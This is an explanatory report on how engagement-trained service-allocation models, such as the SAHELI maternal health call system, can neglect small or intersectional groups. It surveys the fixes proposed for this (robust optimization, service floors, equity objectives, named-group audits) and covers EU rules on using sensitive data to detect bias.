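# Detecting Groups Neglected by Services That Learn from Engagement

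## What it means for a learning service to neglect a group

Adaptive service allocation uses a model to decide who receives a limited service, and its operators keep updating the model from the results of earlier decisions. Health programmes use such models to choose whom to phone, city and welfare offices to choose which cases to take up, and websites to choose what to show. The models learn mostly from records of engagement, such as whether a person picked up, clicked, filed a request or stayed enrolled. Group neglect occurs when one group systematically receives less useful service than others with the same need. It can persist while the service's average results improve, because a small group has little effect on the average.

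### A health line, step by step

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a phone service called mMitra for pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that chose which of these women got a personal call from a health worker. It went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers.

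Health workers enrol women at hospitals or door to door and note their age, education, income bracket, language, phone ownership and stage of pregnancy. Each woman then gets automated voice messages of a minute or two. Many stop listening, and about 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker brings some of them back, but there are far too few workers. When Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, described the running system, some 20,000 women were enrolling each month and the workers could make 1,000 calls a week, roughly one call for every five new women. The weekly routine went like this:

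1. The software marks each woman as engaged or not engaged. "Engaged" means that she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds.
2. A model estimates her chance of being engaged next week, with a call and without one.
3. From these chances the software computes a priority score, the Whittle index. This is the smallest reward for leaving her uncalled that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling, looking ahead over many weeks.
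4. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.
5. The listening logs change next week's scores, and the records of who responded to calls become training data for later versions of the model.

The score favours women whose predicted chance of engaging would rise most after a call. In an invented example, a call would raise one woman's chance from 10% to 30% and another's from 80% to 85%, so the first woman gets the call. A third woman, whose chance would rise only from 10% to 12%, ranks below both, however badly she needs the information.

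The system worked by the usual measure. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, those whose calls the model scheduled had 32% fewer lapses in engagement than those who got no calls. Calling women in simple rotation cut lapses by only 5%, which could be due to chance. However, the model's advantage over rotation was only weakly significant (p = 0.098). These figures are averages, so they would barely change if a small group gained nothing. If one woman in fifteen had gained nothing and the rest had gained the full 32%, the overall reduction would still have been about 30%.

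### Service received, prediction error and unmet need

An audit systematically checks how a system treats people by comparing some quantity between groups. The easiest quantity to count is service received. In SAHELI, women with little or no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up around 30% of the enrolled and almost 40% of the called. ARMMAN wanted calls to favour poorer and less educated women, and they did. The quarter of women who had listened least beforehand also gained the most, with 39 extra seconds of listening over three months compared with an average of 12. None of this looks like neglect, but the team compared education and income one at a time, and ARMMAN deliberately does not collect caste or religion, so nobody could compare groups by either.

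Prediction error is the gap between what a model forecasts for a group and what happens to that group. A model is calibrated if, among people given the same predicted probability, the outcome occurs at that rate. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*: of the cases with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the event. They also show why an overall check can mislead. If a model's forecasts are ten points too high for one half of its users and ten points too low for the other half, its average error is zero.

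Unmet need is the number of people who need the service and do not get it. It can differ sharply between groups that receive equal service. Suppose a phone service calls 20 of 100 women in a northern district and 20 of 100 in a southern one. If 25 women in the north and 50 in the south need a call, and every call reaches someone in need, unmet need is 5 women in the north and 30 in the south. The false-negative rate, the share of people in need whom the system fails to select, is 20% in the north (5 of 25) and 60% in the south (30 of 50). This gap may occur even when the model predicts perfectly who will pick up the phone, because it was not built to predict who needs the call.

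That mismatch comes from a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for need or benefit. The best-known case is an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

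Thirty seconds of listening is also a proxy, and the SAHELI team tested it. Interviewers who did not know which women had received calls completed 1,554 interviews with mothers three months after their due dates. On a question about still taking calcium pills, the called group scored 0.306 and a matched uncalled group scored 0.244 (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the scores were 0.283 and 0.234 (p = 0.098). The chapter calls this second difference significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Listening does seem to carry over into behaviour on average, but these averages do not show whether it does so equally for every group.

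Unmet need also includes the needs of people who never enter the data, whom an audit of subscribers alone would miss. Kilkari, the Indian government's far larger programme of the same kind, sends weekly messages to millions of women. *Can health information through mobile phones close the divide in health behaviours* examined who in the state of Madhya Pradesh was eligible for Kilkari, who enrolled and who was exposed to its messages. Unequal access to phones had already narrowed the eligible population, and marginalised castes and women without education were under-represented among subscribers.

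Even among subscribers, Kilkari's operators have little data for checking whether the service neglects particular groups. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, had listening logs but no demographic data. Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Call*, tested a system that learns the best time to call each woman. Women answered 46.3% of its calls, compared with 44.8% of calls made at random times. About 7% of the women in each arm never answered during the two-week test, and the researchers had no social or demographic data to show who those women were.

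### Why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

Suppose now that the attributes are on file. A health line has 400 users, 100 in each of four groups, all with the same need. It serves them at these rates:

| | Rural | Urban | Rural and urban together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Young | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Old and young together | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A report broken down by age shows 60% for both old and young users, and one broken down by place shows 60% for both rural and urban users. Yet old urban and young rural users get half the service that old rural and young urban users get.

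Let *a* be +1 for old users and −1 for young ones, and let *r* be +1 for rural users and −1 for urban ones. The service rate in every cell is then 60 + 20·*a*·*r*. A report by age averages over *r*, so the product term cancels and both age groups show a rate of 60. With a third attribute *s*, such as whether the woman shares her phone, the rate could be 60 + 20·*a*·*r*·*s*. Reports on pairs of attributes would then also show 60 for every group, and the gap would appear only when an auditor breaks down the rates by all three attributes together.

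The example adapts one from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017). In their version, a classifier approves all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. It approves half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people, but no Black women. They named this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and found milder versions of it when they applied standard learning methods to real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common methods for making models fair often equalise results on single attributes but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

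An intersectional group is defined by two or more attributes together. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of white women older than 60, in contrast to a group such as all men, which is defined by one attribute. Ten yes-or-no attributes yield 1,024 combinations if every attribute is specified, and 59,049 if an auditor may leave any of them unspecified.

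Any of these can be a named group, which is one that somebody chose to check before looking at the data. For example, an auditor might write down "women over 60", then open the records and find that the line called 30% of them. A discovered group is one that a search of the data turns up. A search through 5,000 records might find 140 women with shared phones and evening jobs, whom nobody had thought of as a group, and show that the line called 9% of them.

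The neglect this report covers is emergent, meaning that nobody chose the disparity and nobody had listed the group in advance. SAHELI's design shows how this could happen. Few women in the training data had ever received a call, so the developers sorted women into 20 clusters by how their listening tended to change and gave everyone in a cluster the same estimates. They assigned each new woman to a cluster using only her social and demographic details. Verma and colleagues (2023) report that the estimates had an average error of 0.40, on probabilities that run from 0 to 1, though some of that is probably noise in individual histories. Clustering was sensible for a charity with little data and computing power, but it also means that a small group whose members respond differently from the rest of their cluster gets the cluster's score. There is no evidence that this harmed anyone in SAHELI.

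The missing attribute need not be a social one. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined forecasts for Alzheimer's patients that give a range meant to contain the true value a set share of the time. Overall, the ranges met this target. For high-risk patients, they fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target level audited. The ranges were on target on average for groups defined by sex, age, education and race, but fell short by a mean of 6.1 percentage points for groups defined by clinical risk. An auditor who checked only the usual demographic groups would have passed these models.

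### Too little service and too many checks

The counterpart of neglect is excess scrutiny, which requires different measurements. Selection by a health line is a benefit, so the harm falls on people in need whom the system passes over. When a welfare office uses a model to pick recipients for fraud investigation, selection is a burden, and the harm falls on people investigated without good reason. If the office investigates 10% of single mothers and 5% of other recipients, and errors are equally common in both groups, single mothers are investigated at twice the rate of other recipients. The relevant statistic is the false-positive rate, the share of blameless people whom the system flags.

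Most welfare audits concern scrutiny, so their findings should be applied to neglect with some care. An investigation leaves a case file and often an aggrieved person who knows it happened, whereas a call that nobody made leaves very little evidence. Scrutiny can also turn into neglect, as when a family loses a benefit because it could not produce documents in time. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that a system may save an agency money by shifting the burden of investigation, delay and appeal onto recipients, and that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive policy.

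### Four views on finding or protecting such groups

Supporters of auditing named groups want people who know the service and its history to choose the groups, measure how each one fares and correct the gaps. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, did this for the kind of model behind SAHELI and report much fairer allocation between predefined groups with little loss of overall benefit. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection at once, even if the groups overlap. Advocates of automated search want a procedure, rather than a person, to find the groups in the data and show which ones the system serves worst. Modenesi and colleagues, for example, use one part of the data to group cases by how their features predict the outcome, without looking at any model's errors,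 and then measure the errors within each group in another part. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) sets out a third approach, which is to train the model for the worst case over all populations close to the observed one. This protects a minority without anyone identifying it, and so keeps it from shrinking as dissatisfied users leave.

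These views differ first on how finely to divide people. Kearns and colleagues note that no imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable group, since one such group consists of exactly the people it got wrong. Chance also limits how small the groups can usefully be. At a true service rate of 60%, the observed rate in a group of 100 will usually fall within ten points of the truth, and in a group of 10 only within about thirty. The 20-point shortfall in the four-group example would stand out with 100 people per group but mean little with 10. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains that as groups get finer, the uncertainty of each estimate outgrows the disparity. It proposes penalising a model only for gaps larger than chance can explain, though it acknowledges that this can leave a real disparity in a small group uncorrected. A short list of named groups avoids most of these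 problems but misses any group not on the list.

The other disagreements are about evidence. All four approaches rely on recorded outcomes, so it matters whether clicks, costs or seconds of listening measure need, and whether any method can account for people who never enrolled or have already left. A service that keeps learning may change before an audit of it is finished. A discovered group may be a statistical pattern that matches no set of people who were harmed. Many of those with the strongest reason to look for neglect, such as journalists, regulators and users, cannot access the system's data.

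## How learning from engagement drives a group away, and the case for protecting groups without finding them

Services that learn from engagement learn mostly from the people who still use them. If a group gets worse service and its members leave sooner, it supplies less of the data for the next model, which may then fit the group even less well. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loop with a simple mathematical model and base their argument for worst-case training on it.

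### How a badly served group shrinks

Each user in the model suffers some loss, a number for how badly the service works for that person, such as the share of predictions about them that are wrong. The higher a group's average loss, the lower its retention, meaning the share of its users who are still there in the next period. New users arrive at a steady rate. For each group, then:

users next period = users now × retention rate + new arrivals

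A group stops changing size once departures equal arrivals. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups every period, and the share of each group that leaves equals the group's loss. Group A has a loss of 0.1 and settles at 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 users. Group B has a loss of 0.5 and settles at 2,000. The average loss among current users is then about 0.17, because five in six of them belong to group A. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average is 0.3.

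If both groups begin with 1,000 users, average loss among current users also begins at 30%. It falls to about 22% after five periods and eventually to 17%, but only because badly served users leave. The model never changes, and nobody's service improves. An operator can't detect the problem by counting departures either, because in the long run 1,000 people leave each group every period. The difference in retention rates (90% and 50%) would reveal it, but an operator can calculate those rates only by knowing who belongs to which group.

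Operators may even have a reason to prefer the unequal result. If a second model gave both groups a loss of 0.3, each group would settle at about 3,300 users. The service would have 6,700 users in total instead of 12,000, and its average loss would be 30% instead of 17%. A real service might be able to help group B with less harm to group A, but an operator who watches only total users and average loss would have little reason to try.

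### What retraining adds

The example so far holds the model fixed. Ordinary training minimises average loss over the available data, so each group counts in proportion to its share of them. When group B falls from half the data to a sixth, its errors count for a third as much as before.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated retraining with two groups that started equal in size and about equally well served. One straight boundary could classify both groups accurately, but the best boundary for one group alone did no better than chance on the other. Each group gained 1,000 users a round, and users left in proportion to the errors they experienced. Random variation made one group slightly smaller, retraining shifted the boundary slightly in favour of the larger group, and the imbalance grew over successive rounds. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group dropped sharply after about 300 rounds.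 By round 500, almost none of the data came from that group, even though 1,000 new members still arrived every round. The larger group lost almost no users and kept growing.

Small imbalances do not always grow like this. For *k* groups of equal size and equal loss, the researchers proved that the balance is unstable whenever

ρ > *k*(1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here ν is the retention rate and ν′ is its slope, or how fast retention drops as loss rises. The quantity ρ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the groups' loss gradients. It measures how much the groups' losses can change when their shares of the data shift slightly.

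Their simplest example is a service that must choose a single number for everyone. Half of the users want −1, half want +1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. Minimising average loss gives the mean, 0, which leaves both groups with a loss of 1. If the retention rate is e^(−loss), about 37% of users stay each round. The left side of the condition is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. If the +1 group becomes slightly larger and pulls the mean to a small value *m*, its loss falls to about 1 − 2*m* and the other group's rises to about 1 + 2*m*. After that round's departures and arrivals, the mean is about 1.10*m*, so the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round until the service caters to one group.

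In the same calculation, the imbalance shrinks if people leave much more readily. With a retention rate of e^(−2·loss), only 14% of users stay each round, and the imbalance falls by about a third per round because most users are newcomers, who come equally from both groups. In this example at least, amplification depends on many users staying from one round to the next.

### Which fairness rule keeps a group present

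*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether imposing a standard fairness rule every time the model is retrained would stop the loop. In the paper's setup, each person has a score, and the service accepts people who score above a threshold, which may differ between two groups. The service minimises average loss subject to one of four rules: the groups must have the same threshold, acceptance rate, false-positive rate or loss.

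If people leave because the service makes mistakes about them, equal loss keeps the two groups in proportion to their arrivals. Under the other rules, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. In the simulations, one group ended up as a small minority under these rules even in some cases where more of its members were arriving. This happens because the rules tie the two thresholds together but still give the larger group more weight in the average. As that group grows, both thresholds move towards the value that suits it.

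The best rule depends on what makes people leave. Borrowers and job applicants may give up because they are rejected, even if the rejection was correct. Equal acceptance rates would then do what equal loss does in the first case. Some people may leave because the service seems to reward the unqualified as readily as the qualified, which calls for another rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever drives departures, and they acknowledge that operators seldom know what this is. Their evidence comes from theory and simulated departures, including those they added to a census dataset.

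Even the right rule has two drawbacks. A service can equalise losses by serving the better-off group worse, which helps nobody. The service must also know each person's group to equalise losses or acceptance rates, so neither rule can protect a group that nobody has thought of.

### Training for the worst-off share

Even if somebody has thought of a group, the service often cannot record who belongs to it. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, point out that American creditors generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex, although regulators still expect them to lend fairly. European data protection law also sets extra conditions for collecting such information.

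Distributionally robust optimization can protect groups without identifying them. In its simplest form, the method ranks users by their loss and minimises the average loss of the worst-off share. Suppose seven of ten users have a loss of 0.1 and the other three have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The overall average is 0.25, but the worst-off fifth, the last two users, average 0.7. No group that makes up at least a fifth of the users can have a higher average than that, because these two users have the highest losses. If training lowers the average for the worst-off fifth to 0.3, every group of at least that size will average 0.3 or less, including groups that nobody has identified.

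Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version. The developer chooses α, the share of users that the smallest protected group must have, and trains the model to minimise

*R* = min over η of { *C* · √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η }, where *C* = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

The threshold η separates tolerable losses from high ones. The small plus sign turns negative values into zero, so users whose loss is below η drop out of the calculation. Each user above η counts by the square of the difference between their loss and η. If η were 0.5 in the ten-user example, only the users at 0.6 and 0.8 would count, and the one at 0.8 would count nine times as much. The method guarantees that every group with a share of at least α has an average loss no higher than *R*. Developers can find a good η by trial, so the method requires only a small change to ordinary training.

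The guarantee can also continue to hold as users come and go. If a group's share of new arrivals is above α, and *R* stays low enough for most of its existing members to remain, its share of all users stays above α and the guarantee still covers it in the next round. The researchers concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In their two-group simulation, however, the method kept accuracy at about 80% in the group that ordinary training had driven away. When the minority made up just 1% of users, its accuracy was still 75%.

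They also tested the method on people using software that suggests the next word as they type. They trained the software on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier project had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They made ten versions by applying each of two training methods to five mixtures of the dialects. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

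Such a rise in retention can double a group's eventual size. With 1,000 arrivals a period, a group with 70% retention settles at about 3,300 users and one with 85% retention at about 6,700. But these workers only stated an intention, and the researchers simulated what would happen over time. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily write that way. The study shows that the method can improve service for a minority dialect without using dialect labels in training, but it did not test whether people who write in that dialect would stay with a real service.

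Hashimoto's team also makes a moral argument for the method. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that maximising the welfare of the worst-off group is both fair and stable, because minorities then have reason to keep taking part. The team treats accuracy as the good to be distributed. It does not resolve the familiar objections to Rawls, such as the objection that his principle is extremely risk-averse.

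### Noise, very small groups and unequal results

A high loss may mean that the model serves someone badly, or just that the record is wrong. Suppose that faulty logging marks 5 of every 100 women on a health line as never listening, even if they do. If a model trains on the tenth with the highest loss, half of its training records could then be errors that it cannot fix. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and noted that an attacker could create high-loss cases that look just like a minority.

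In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied distributionally robust optimization to large real datasets and found relatively poor and very unstable performance, which they traced in part to outliers. They improved both performance and stability by keeping the most suspicious cases from dominating the loss. This carries a risk, because a very small group that the model serves terribly may look like a set of outliers. *Contextures* (2025), a later work from the same line of research, warns that robust training can produce nearly the same model as ordinary training unless developers add strong regularisation, stop early or change the loss function. It also doubts that the many methods proposed over the past decade do better on new populations.

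Lahoti and colleagues handle noise differently. They train a second model, the adversary, to use people's features and recorded outcomes to predict where the main model makes large errors. They then train the main model with more weight on those cases. A simple adversary can easily find errors concentrated among, say, older rural users, but it has trouble picking out random recording errors, which are scattered among all kinds of people. On three standard datasets covering income, law school admission and reoffending, the method improved accuracy for the worst-off group and beat existing alternatives. It still did worse when the recorded outcomes were unreliable.

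Another difficulty is that the guarantee does not cover groups smaller than α. If α is 10%, a group that makes up 1% of users could have a loss of 1.0 while the next 9% have a loss of 0.11, and the worst-off tenth would still average only 0.2. A smaller α extends the guarantee to smaller groups but weakens it. The multiplier *C* is about 5.7 when α is 20% and about 140 when α is 1%, so a few extreme cases can dominate. The simulated 1% minority still did well, but the data were clean and artificial.

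The method also does not aim for equal results. By its standard, a model with losses of 0.2 and 0.3 for two groups is better than one with losses of 0.35 for both. Lahoti's team defends this for services such as health care, where making one group worse off to close a gap would be perverse. But an auditor who compares acceptance or false-negative rates may still find large differences between groups. Hashimoto's team considers its method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered historical discrimination.

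In a recent alternative that gives up the groups' anonymity, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) train a model so that its overall results stay stable when the share of a known group changes. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall acceptance rate can range from 40% to 80% depending on the mix of people. The width of that range is the gap between the groups, so limiting one limits the other. They argue that considering only this kind of change lets their method give meaningful guarantees about a model's behaviour after deployment, which distributionally robust optimization does not. The method can help protect a particular group, but only if the training data records who belongs to it.

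### Are the upweighted people a group?

Robust training gives some people more weight, but an auditor who lists those people may not have isolated the neglected group. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them from a badly served minority, and the model fails half of this minority and a tenth of everyone else. The method will give extra weight to 50 minority users and 90 others. Minority members make up 36% of the list but only 10% of all users, which is a useful clue, but most of the people on the list belong to the majority.

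The threshold η can make the list match the worst-off group exactly, but only if everyone in a group has the same loss. The more losses vary within groups, the more the list mixes unlucky individuals with members of a group that shares a problem. A group that gets good service on average can also contain a large minority who get bad service, and the method may then work mainly on them.

The list also has no rule for membership. People are on it because their losses are high, so finding that they have high losses proves nothing, and nobody can tell whether a new user belongs until the model has failed that person. Retraining may also change who is on it. Lahoti and colleagues' adversary comes closer to a description because it is a function of people's features. In their experiments, a linear adversary worked best, and its weights clustered near 1 and near 4. An analyst could see which features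 raise the weight. But the function also uses the recorded outcome, which is unknown when the service decides whom to help. In either case, an auditor would still have to describe the people without referring to the outcome or the loss and find the same shortfall in new data.

### People who stay enrolled but are never selected

A group can also go without service while its members remain enrolled. This happens in restless bandits, the kind of model behind SAHELI. Each person is an "arm", and the planner can select only a few people in each round. The bandits are called "restless" because people's states keep changing whether or not the planner selects them. A common policy, which SAHELI followed, is to select the people with the highest Whittle index.

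Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 people with ten selections a round for 1,000 rounds. A simple rotation would have selected each person 100 times. Of the 100 people, the index policy never selected about half, and it selected 30% of them more than 50 times.

This starvation can happen even when the model has no errors. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, found the same pattern while assuming that the planner knows how everyone would respond and that selection helps every person. Because selection helps some people slightly more than others, the same people can rank highest every round, and someone who always ranks eleventh for ten places is never selected.

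Starvation can also reinforce itself. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes how people who never get a call may stop following health advice and reach a state where a call would do little to help. Their index then stays low. A planner that is still learning also gets no evidence of how the people it never selects would respond.

But not everyone the planner ignores is neglected. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes programme with a few blood sugar monitors to send out. One group is comfortable with technology and improves quickly with a monitor, a second improves more slowly, and a third dislikes technology but improves without one. A planner who maximises total improvement favours the first group. The second group is neglected because its members need monitors and do not get them,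 while monitors sent to the third group would be wasted.

### Service floors and what they cost

A service floor guarantees every person a minimum chance of selection, so it protects every group, however small, without needing group labels or a measure of loss that outliers could distort. If each person has at least a 5.6% chance of selection per round, any 30 people will together receive at least about 1.7 selections per round on average.

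Herlihy and colleagues measured the loss in benefit by simulating 100 people over 180 rounds, with 20 selections per round. They scored benefit on a scale from 0% for doing nothing to 100% for the unrestricted index policy.

| Policy | Minimum expected selections per person | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Index, no floor | 0 | 100% |
| 5.6% chance per round | 10 | 88.7% |
| 10% chance per round | 18 | 80.8% |
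| Strict rotation | 36 | 57.0% |

Guaranteeing everyone half of an equal share thus lost about a fifth of the benefit, much less than full equality did. Some of that loss comes from the method used, which fixes each person's chance in advance and ignores how they are currently doing. Even with no floor, it kept only 97.4% of the benefit. A simpler rule uses the index most of the time but sets aside selections at random points for people who are due one. It kept 90.8% and 81.5% of the benefit at the same two floors, and it spread selections more evenly.

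Li and Varakantham guarantee each person a minimum number of selections in every window of time. Their planner follows the index until someone's guarantee is about to be missed, then gives that person the last place on the list. With two selections guaranteed in every 30 or 50 rounds, the policy still beat simple alternatives. The results were much worse with a 15-round window, where the guarantee can't be met because 100 people need 200 selections and ten per round provide only 150. They also allow a minimum for a whole region, which restricts the planner less, but the planner could meet it by selecting the same few residents every time.

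The main weakness of a uniform floor is that it ignores need, so groups with greater need will still have more of it unmet. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, also object that such floors ignore differences between people. They propose making each person's chance of selection proportional to benefit, defined as how much more often the person would be in a good state if always selected than if never selected. Someone who would gain 40 percentage points would be four times as likely to get a place as someone who would gain 10. The planner can learn these benefits as it goes, and they prove that its average departure from the fair shares shrinks towards zero when it selects one person per round. However, people who respond poorly because the service does not suit them would still receive little.

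### Objectives that balance outcomes between groups

Killian and colleagues compare two equity objectives with the planner's usual aim of maximising total benefit. Maximin puts the worst-off group first. Nash welfare multiplies the groups' outcomes, so a gain counts for more in a group that has little. In one of their examples, the planner has two units of help to give. Group 1 starts with an outcome of 1 and gains 2 from each unit, while group 2 starts with 4 and gains 4 from each.

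| Objective | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 5 | 4 | 9 |

In their simulation of a maternal health line, with 200 mothers and 60 selections a round, the equity objectives lowered the total outcome by at most 15% and made outcomes two to four times more equal between groups. In some of the diabetes simulations, they barely lowered the total. These results are encouraging, but the three groups of mothers were defined by how strongly they responded to a call. Real groups, such as castes or districts, would contain both strong and weak responders, so the loss in total outcome could be different.

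Both objectives can also go wrong. In an artificial test where two groups barely responded to help, maximin kept sending it to them, which lowered the total. Nash welfare gave too much to a group with only five members until the researchers corrected for group size. For a service with few resources, maximin's problem is the more serious one, because the worst-off group may benefit least from the help it offers. Spending more on that group will achieve little if it needs a different service.

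Recent work makes these objectives more practical. Almasi and Anahideh (2025), in *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback*, first divide the budget between demographic groups and then choose the most responsive people within each. Their method allows for results that take months to appear and for participants who join and leave in cohorts. In tests on education and job-training data, it achieved better total outcomes than the alternatives while keeping the distribution equitable. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, adjust the Whittle index to guarantee a long-run completion rate for each group's jobs. They find that fairness reduces profit, but by less as capacity grows. Both methods, like those of Killian and colleagues, protect only groups defined in advance.

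## The case for auditing named groups

Robust training and service floors protect people without anyone naming the groups they belong to. Supporters of named-group audits think someone should name these groups, drawing on the law, the history of the service and the testimony of people it has failed.

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out this view for health care in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Their 29 recommendations drew on input from more than 350 people from 58 countries. They ask developers to identify "contextualised groups of interest" in advance, meaning people who share an attribute with a known or suspected link to worse outcomes in the use at hand. Developers can find these groups by reviewing published evidence, consulting specialists and people with lived experience, and analysing the data. Some groups, such as refugees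 and people with severe disabilities, are at risk almost everywhere, while the risk to others, such as a marginalised caste, depends on the place.

### Why choose the groups first

Discrimination law already names many of the groups that an audit could check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main grounds in European law as race and ethnicity, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. The law also covers neutral rules that mainly disadvantage one of these groups. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice found that a pension rule based on part-time work discriminated indirectly, because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. An operator can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The operator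 may therefore have to justify a shortfall among women even when it might not have to justify one in an arbitrary cluster of users.

Testing a short list of groups also requires less data and raises fewer false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tests 1,024 combinations of attributes should expect about 51 false alarms even if the service treats everyone alike. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests but requires more data. Suppose a service reaches 60% of other users but only 50% of one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, an auditor running a single test needs about 385 people from the group and as many others for comparison. An auditor who corrects for 1,024 tests needs about 1,180 of each.

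Less strict corrections narrow this advantage. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. For yes-or-no outcomes, its guarantee holds in large samples even when the groups overlap.

An audit that chooses its groups in advance still needs enough people in each one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to calculate beforehand how many people they need in each group. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical risk models, combines comparisons fixed in advance with a minimum group size. It shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap in error rates as large as the observed one. It flags groups below the minimum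 size instead of testing them, because failing to detect a gap in a small group is no evidence that the gap is absent.

The last reason to audit named groups is that people can understand the result and argue with it. A woman of 65 knows that she belongs to "women over 60". She can join a complaint, and the operator can dispute the count or offer a reason for the difference. Neither could do much with a group defined as everyone whose weighted sum of 18 attributes exceeds some threshold.

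### Data that the auditor may not have

Often nobody has recorded who belongs to the group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives the usual reasons: the institution never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. Missing answers can also distort the audit. If the worst-served members of a group are the least willing to state their ethnicity, the group will look better served than it is.

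Services can have good reasons not to ask people which groups they belong to. ARMMAN deliberately leaves out caste and religion, and Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not age or gender. An operator can therefore check fairly easily how it treats women over 60, but it needs a special legal basis to check how it treats Muslim women over 60.

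The EU's AI Act provides such a basis, and it recently became broader. The original exception covered only providers, meaning developers, of high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced it with a new Article 4a. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

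- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
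- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For the newly covered organisations, the article singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which describes adaptive service allocation well. The conditions are less suitable for such services because a model that keeps learning can develop a new bias after its operator has corrected an old one, and by then the operator may have had to delete the data that would reveal it. The ban on access by other parties also seems to leave little room for outside auditors.

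The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Parliament and the Council insisted on the stricter one, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The same law postponed the duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias. They now begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as education and essential services, and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 4a expressly creates no duty for the newly covered organisations to check for bias. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

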